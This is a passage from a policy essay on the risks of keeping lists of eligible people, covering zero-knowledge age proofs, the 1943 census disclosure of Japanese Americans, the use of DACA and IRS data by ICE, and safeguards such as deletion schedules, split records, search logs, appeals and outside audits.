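This kind of cryptography makes targeting inversions less likely, because someone who breaks into a website finds no identities to steal. Discord would have had no identity photos to lose if its users could have proved their age this way. But the issuer still has to identify people when they enrol, and its records could leak. The method also can't help a hospital that displays a digital emblem, because an attacker needs to know which system to spare.

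Private credentials also don't make the issuing rules fairer. A refugee whose papers the issuer rejects gets no credential. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi of the browser company Brave warn in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that systems built around central authorities can exclude people and create new points of control. EDRi adds that they can also exclude people who have no adequate smartphone or don't want a face scan. The Commission's specifications provide for in-person enrolment and human help, but the user still needs a device to hold the proof.

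### Whether private checks will spread

Critics fear that better privacy will lead to more checks, because it removes one of the main objections to them. In March 2026 more than 400 security and privacy researchers published a joint statement on age checks. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *Over 400 Cybersecurity and Privacy Experts Warn of Digital ID Threat* quotes their concern that others could use such a system to block internet access for reasons unrelated to safety. EDRi notes that Belgium and Austria are already considering rules that would require people to give their legal identity, not just their age, to use social media or video platforms.

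Some supporters describe the same effect as a benefit. Google's *An age assurance tool for Europe and beyond* presents its technology as overcoming a major obstacle to "universal online age assurance". In July 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said a planned EU law restricting children's use of social media would rely on the age app.

The industry replies that critics are blaming the technology for bad designs. Its trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA, 2026), said the researchers had judged all age checks by the worst centralised ones. In August, the EFF argued that zero-knowledge proofs were no "silver bullet". AVPA answered that the proofs don't require a single issuer or central infrastructure, and that a well-designed system can keep issuers from learning where people use them. Supporters quoted by Biometric Update also want independent testing and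 rules that keep the roles separate.

Adler and colleagues add that refusing to build tools that protect privacy may not prevent checks. Institutions under pressure from fraud and bots could turn to systems that connect a person's legal identity to everything they do online. Experience so far gives this argument some support, since Britain, Australia and many American states required age checks without waiting for a method that protects privacy.

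Where a check is already compulsory, a zero-knowledge proof is a clear improvement on uploading a passport. The critics' case is stronger for checks that nobody would have introduced without zero-knowledge proofs. If 2% of adults can't get a credential and the number of websites that demand one rises from 10 to 100, those adults lose access to ten times as many websites and don't benefit from the better privacy that everyone else gets.

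Like a record of nationality, an anonymous proof of eligibility could have prolonged the June 2026 order by letting Americans keep their access. It would also have protected their privacy, giving them even less reason to object.

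## Rules and institutions that limit the misuse of lists

Cryptography can't stop an issuer from refusing people who qualify, or from giving its enrolment records to someone who wants them for a different purpose. People who join a list therefore also depend on laws and promises. Two American cases show how well such laws and promises protect people when a government wants to use their information for something else.

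### The census and Japanese Americans

From 1910, American law kept individual census answers confidential. Congress suspended that protection in March 1942, three months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The historian Anderson and the statistician Seltzer trace the change to section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Secretary give individual records to other agencies. They concluded that the Census Bureau had helped lobby for the act, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

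During the World War II internment, the Census Bureau gave officials block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans in California and six other states. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the bureau, explains in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau helped make the Japanese American internment possible* that these counts identified no individual but showed which blocks to search. Removing names gives little protection to a group whose members live close together, because officers can knock on every door.

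The Census Bureau also released names at least once. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* describes the Treasury Secretary's request in August 1943 for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, cited a threat to President Roosevelt. But the man had made the threat 17 months earlier and had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia. HeraldNet reports that the bureau provided information on 79 people within seven days of the request.

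Seltzer thought such a quick answer suggested a "well-established path". But he and Anderson found no record that the bureau had released Japanese Americans' names anywhere else, and they hadn't established whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list. The disclosure was legal, as Fordham Now notes. People had answered the 1940 census expecting confidentiality, which wasn't restored until 1947.

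The Census Bureau denied for decades that it had released names, and it had no record of doing so. Researchers found memos about the release in the files of the Commerce Department, which had to approve requests for names.

### The promise to DACA applicants

Since 2012, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) has given some people who came to the United States as children protection from deportation for two years at a time. Applicants give their address and fingerprints to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) and must show that they had no legal status. USCIS and the deportation agency, ICE, both belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

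The government originally promised DACA applicants that their information was "protected from disclosure" to ICE for deportation, except for people who met certain criteria, such as having committed fraud or serious crimes. In September 2017, when the first Trump administration tried to end DACA, USCIS promised only that it would not "proactively" provide the information. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues guidelines that information on DACA recipients will not be proactively* compares the two versions.

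The new wording was much weaker because ICE could already look up the information itself. ProPublica's *ICE has access to DACA recipients' personal information despite promises suggesting otherwise* quotes a 2017 internal email in which a DHS appointee wrote, "ICE already has the information." A DHS lawyer removed a sentence about shared access from draft testimony to Congress, partly because it would probably cause applicants "considerable anxiety". Officials told ProPublica that most users couldn't pull up long lists of people, which makes mass arrests harder but doesn't stop an officer from finding a particular person.

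Applicants also couldn't rely on the courts to enforce the promise. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that they "could not reasonably believe" the government would never use their information for immigration enforcement. The same court cancelled the September 2017 changes because they were part of an unlawful attempt to end DACA. In *Casa de Maryland v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland put both rulings into effect.

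The regulation *Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals* (eCFR, 2022) forbids DHS to use an application to start deportation proceedings against the applicant, except in cases involving crime, fraud, national security or public safety. It also forbids DHS to use the information against relatives. But the regulation creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The protection for applicants also covers only the start of proceedings. Former officials and advocates told ProPublica that tens of thousands of recipients already had deportation orders, and the wording doesn't clearly stop ICE from using their addresses to carry those orders out.

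### How far ICE has used the DACA files

Up to 2021, USCIS rarely referred DACA cases to ICE. *Information on Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found fewer than 900 referrals in nine years, compared with 106,000 denied requests. About 820 of the referrals involved public safety and 80 involved fraud. The count does not include any records that ICE officers looked up themselves.

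ICE arrested 261 DACA recipients and deported 86 between 1 January and 19 November 2025, according to a DHS letter that CBS News obtained. About 500,000 people are in the programme, so roughly one in 1,900 was arrested. DHS said 241 of those arrested had criminal histories, a term it typically applies to pending charges as well as convictions.

These figures don't show how ICE found anyone. PBS's *DACA recipients are being arrested despite deportation protection* describes two arrests in El Paso, of a woman who had shown officers a valid work permit and of a man arriving home with his children. Judges ordered both released, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Detentions of DACA recipients show they're not shielded from Trump's mass deportations*. ICE may have got the man's address from his application, but it has other sources. In August 2025 the Social Security Administration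 agreed to search its records for about 50,000 immigrants a month and send ICE their addresses, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration shares immigrants' addresses with DHS*. The arrests don't prove that ICE used DACA files, and keeping those files secret wouldn't hide people whose addresses are also in other records.

Recipients can also lose protection while they wait for renewal. NOTUS reports that the median renewal took 2.3 months in the 2026 fiscal year, up from half a month the year before. Santos Cid's *Texas DACA recipients fearful as protected status expires* (2026) describes how delays leave people unable to work legally and exposed to deportation. The government still has their addresses, so an exclusion inversion can make a targeting inversion possible. Axios' *Trump abandons Dreamers despite past sympathy* (2026) treats the slower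 renewals and an April 2026 Board of Immigration Appeals opinion as the administration's two main ways of weakening protection.

### Limiting purpose by statute

The keeper of a list can change its own policy much more easily than Congress can change a law. American health officials had long refused to share data about patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, with ICE, but they began sharing it in June 2025. MyAttorneyUSA's *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026) reports that a judge later allowed them to share basic details.

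Tax records have stronger protection, because section 6103 of the tax code restricts disclosure. Even so, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed in April 2025 to share immigrants' information with DHS. ICE asked about 1.28 million people, but the IRS could verify only 47,289 of them (under 4%). The IRS also gave DHS data on thousands of people by mistake, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (2026).

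Opponents used the statute to challenge the sharing in court. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Prohibits ICE Use of IRS Data in Immigration Enforcement* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge barred ICE from using the tax data, finding that the sharing probably broke section 6103. But later that month an appeals court in Washington refused to block the sharing in a separate case. BriefGlance's *DC Circuit Upholds IRS-DHS Data Sharing, Rejects Activist Groups' Challenge*, which relies on the account of a group that supported the government, says the court found the programme lawful.

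A statute can therefore help people challenge a new use, but it may not stop the data from being shared before a court rules. Congress can also suspend the statute, as it did in 1942. A strict limit also blocks helpful uses that nobody foresaw. Officials who wanted to use tax records to find families missing out on a benefit might need Congress to add an exception first.

A Senate bill would write DACA's promise of confidentiality into law. According to Congress.wiki's *Protect Dreamer Confidentiality Act of 2025* (2025), it would bar DHS from giving application data to ICE except to run the programme, stop fraud, address specific national security concerns or investigate felonies unrelated to immigration status. The bill was introduced in July 2025 and was still in committee five months later.

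### Keeping less information for less time

The keeper of a list can record that somebody passed a check without keeping the document that proved it. The EU age app, for example, gives websites only the result "over 18". But then nobody can recheck old decisions. If an issuer learns that an employee accepted forged passports, it may have to ask everyone that employee approved to prove their age again. Keeping only the result also does little to protect DACA applicants, because the fact that they qualify is itself dangerous information.

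A list keeper that needs personal details can delete them on a fixed schedule. American gun dealers check buyers through an FBI system. A permanent record of approved buyers would amount to a national register of gun owners, which federal law forbids. Since 2004 the FBI has had to destroy approved buyers' identifying details within 24 hours, where it could previously keep them for up to 90 days. If a system approves 1,000 people a day, that change cuts the number of records a thief could steal from 90,000 to 1,000.

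But the FBI also used the older records to correct mistakes. Federal auditors found in 2002 that over six months it had used them to start recovering guns in 235 cases where it had wrongly approved the buyer. It couldn't have started 228 of those recoveries if it had deleted the records after a day.

### Splitting and destroying records

A computer can split a record between two keepers so that neither can read it alone. To split the digit 7, it picks a random digit, say 9, and gives it to one keeper. It gives the other keeper 8, because 9 + 8 = 17, which ends in 7. Neither keeper can learn anything about the original from one digit, because all ten possibilities remain equally likely.

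The American government proposed a similar arrangement in 1993 for the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators unlock them. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Both belonged to the executive branch, so a president who wanted to misuse the keys could have pressured both. Two keepers in different countries would be harder to control, but every legitimate lookup would need both of them, and if either lost its half, nobody could recover the record.

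The keeper of a list also needs a way to destroy it before an enemy seizes it, as the Taliban seized the former Afghan government's records. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population registry, which the German occupiers were using to find Jews and expose forged identity papers. The fire destroyed only about 15% of the records, and the Germans executed a dozen of those involved.

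A modern keeper could encrypt the list and store the key on a few devices that its staff can destroy within minutes. Without the key, every encrypted copy is unreadable, including the backups. The keeper has to arrange this in advance, because it can't retrieve unencrypted spreadsheets that staff have already emailed.

Destroying a list in an emergency can also harm the people it is meant to protect. An Afghan interpreter might need the destroyed file to prove a right to relocation, but carrying a copy past a Taliban checkpoint would be dangerous. A second keeper in a safe country could hold an encrypted copy. The list's original keeper could also require two people to approve its destruction, so that one panicked or dishonest official can't wipe it unnecessarily.

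### Logging searches and setting end dates

A log of who searched a list, for whom and why makes misuse easier to discover. ICE's searches of immigration databases leave such a record, but former officials suggested to ProPublica that audits were infrequent. Estonia has an online record, covering many government agencies, that shows residents when their data was viewed, so they can question a search themselves. A public authority can't always show people these entries immediately, because an entry might warn a suspect about an investigation. The log is also sensitive, since it shows whom officials are interested in.

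A keeper that controls the only copy of a log can destroy the evidence against itself. In the tax case, the plaintiffs' *Community Economic Development Center of SEMA v. Bessent Jan. 30 2026 Filing* (2026) states that the IRS admitted destroying records related to ICE's requests. An outside body should therefore get a copy of each entry as the keeper writes it.

An end date forces lawmakers to decide whether they still need a programme. When Britain abolished its identity card scheme in 2010, Parliament gave officials two months to destroy the scheme's register, and they shredded the hard drives. The roughly 15,000 people who had bought cards lost both the cards and the £30 fee.

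The records must expire when the protection does. A DACA recipient's protection ends after two years unless it is renewed, but their address stays in government databases. The Migration Policy Institute estimates in *Millions of Previously Protected U.S. Immigrants Have Been Exposed to Deportation* that the Trump administration has ended temporary protections for as many as 2.5 million people. If a government must keep some records, for example to defend a decision in court, it could at least keep enforcement officers from accessing them.

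### Making refusals fairer

Published criteria help people judge whether to apply and give them grounds to contest a refusal, but they achieve little if the decision-maker doesn't have to follow them. DACA's rules list detailed criteria on age, residence, education and criminal record, yet USCIS can refuse someone who meets all of them. It must give its decision in writing, but the applicant can't appeal within the agency or ask it to reconsider.

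American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to request those reasons. An AI company that rejects a security firm could likewise explain that the firm registered too recently. But reasons also help fraudsters improve their next application, so the company might reasonably withhold the signals it uses to detect forged documents.

An appeal works better if the person who hears it doesn't work for the organization that made the decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users of online platforms can take disputes about removed posts or suspended accounts to certified outside bodies. Users pay little or nothing, but the outside body's decision doesn't bind the platform. For access to a hacking tool, a binding appeal would be fairer, as long as the company could keep the account suspended until the reviewer decided.

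With several independent issuers, a person wrongly refused by one can apply to another. If each of three issuers wrongly refuses 5% of qualified people, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse only 0.05³ of them, or one in 8,000. If all three use the same document-checking software, they could all refuse the same 5%. They may also refuse the same people because they fear the same penalties, as banks did.

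Having more issuers gives impostors more chances. If each issuer wrongly accepts 1% of impostors, an impostor who tries three has about a 3% chance of success. Web browsers accept security certificates from many issuers. In 2011, intruders broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued a false certificate for Google, which had never been its customer. Attackers used the certificate to spy on people in Iran.

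People without documents need another way to prove who they are. In Canadian federal elections, a voter without identification can make a written declaration and have another voter from the same polling station vouch for them. A voter can normally vouch for only one person, which makes large-scale fraud difficult. This method doesn't help newcomers who know nobody nearby, and it would be too weak a check for access to dangerous tools unless the person vouching also risked losing access.

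Gatekeepers should also publish how often they refuse people who qualify. Successful appeals are a poor measure, since many people never appeal. If a company refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 appeal and 60 win, it could report only 60 mistakes. If a second team then re-examines a random 200 of the original refusals and finds 30 wrong, the likely total is about 150. Britain's review of its refusals to members of Afghan special units shows how many mistakes re-examining refusals can find. Such reviews need skilled staff and still miss people who never applied.

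### Protecting people without identifying them

Sometimes it is safest not to keep a list. A service can instead protect everybody by default, as California lets chatbot operators do. The FTC preferred authenticating email senders to building a registry. But default protection can restrict people who don't need it. It also fails when resources are scarce, because the police can't watch every house, and when protection has to be selective, because an air defence crew can't defend anyone if it spares every aircraft.

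Another approach is to list dangerous acts instead of permitted people. Many colour photocopiers and image editors detect banknotes and block copying, whoever the user is. Anthropic's filter against the jailbreak behind the June 2026 order works similarly. The approach works poorly when the same act can be helpful or harmful, as with writing an exploit, or when people can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. It also requires somebody to inspect what everyone does, which can be more intrusive than checking an identity once.

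A government or company can also restrict the capability itself. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, so that enemies couldn't use it to guide weapons precisely. It could do this without knowing who the civilian users were. But a radio station at a known location could measure the error and broadcast a correction, and the US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations for ships, undoing a restriction that another part of the government had imposed. Military receivers also used secret keys to get the accurate signal, so there was still a group of permitted users, though a much smaller one.

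### What an outside auditor could see

Secrecy protects the people on a list from attackers, but it also hides the gatekeeper's mistakes and prejudices. Publishing the names lets outsiders see who is missing, but it also identifies the people on the list to anyone who wants to harm them. Publishing only the totals helps when the groups are large, but not for the smallest AI tiers.

An outside auditor could examine the list without publishing it. To detect both kinds of inversion, the auditor would need:

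- every version of the rules, including agreements to share data, with the date of each change;
- a random sample of accepted and refused applications, with names removed where possible;
- a live copy of the search log, including searches by other agencies;
- permission to submit test applications from people who clearly qualify but have unusual documents;
- access to live systems and backups, to check that the keeper has deleted records on time.

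Each log entry could include a hash of the entry before it. If the keeper later removed or altered an entry, the hashes would no longer match the auditor's copy. The keeper could still leave a search out of the log from the start, so the auditor would also need records from the agency that received the answer. For example, the GAO's count of DACA referrals didn't include ICE's own searches. Anderson and Seltzer likewise found their evidence outside the Census Bureau.

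Random checks are good at finding common misuse. If 2% of searches are improper, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of including at least one. If only one search in 10,000 is improper, the chance falls to about 1.5%. Random checks would probably miss someone who looks up a single former partner or political opponent, so the auditor should also investigate complaints and examine unusual searches.

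The auditor could publish error rates, the number of searches by each agency and any change of purpose, while combining groups too small to report safely. The auditor should inspect files on the keeper's premises and keep only search logs that use codes instead of names, to avoid creating another list that could be stolen. The keeper shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss the auditor, since an auditor who depends on the keeper for work has a reason to overlook problems.

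An auditor also needs the power to stop improper sharing, or at least to report it quickly. According to Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says*, the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the agreement between the IRS and ICE didn't meet taxpayer confidentiality requirements, but by then the IRS had already handed over data. Congress had made the 1943 census disclosure legal, so no auditor could have forbidden it. But an auditor with a copy of the request could have made the disclosure public long before Anderson and Seltzer found the memos more than sixty years later.
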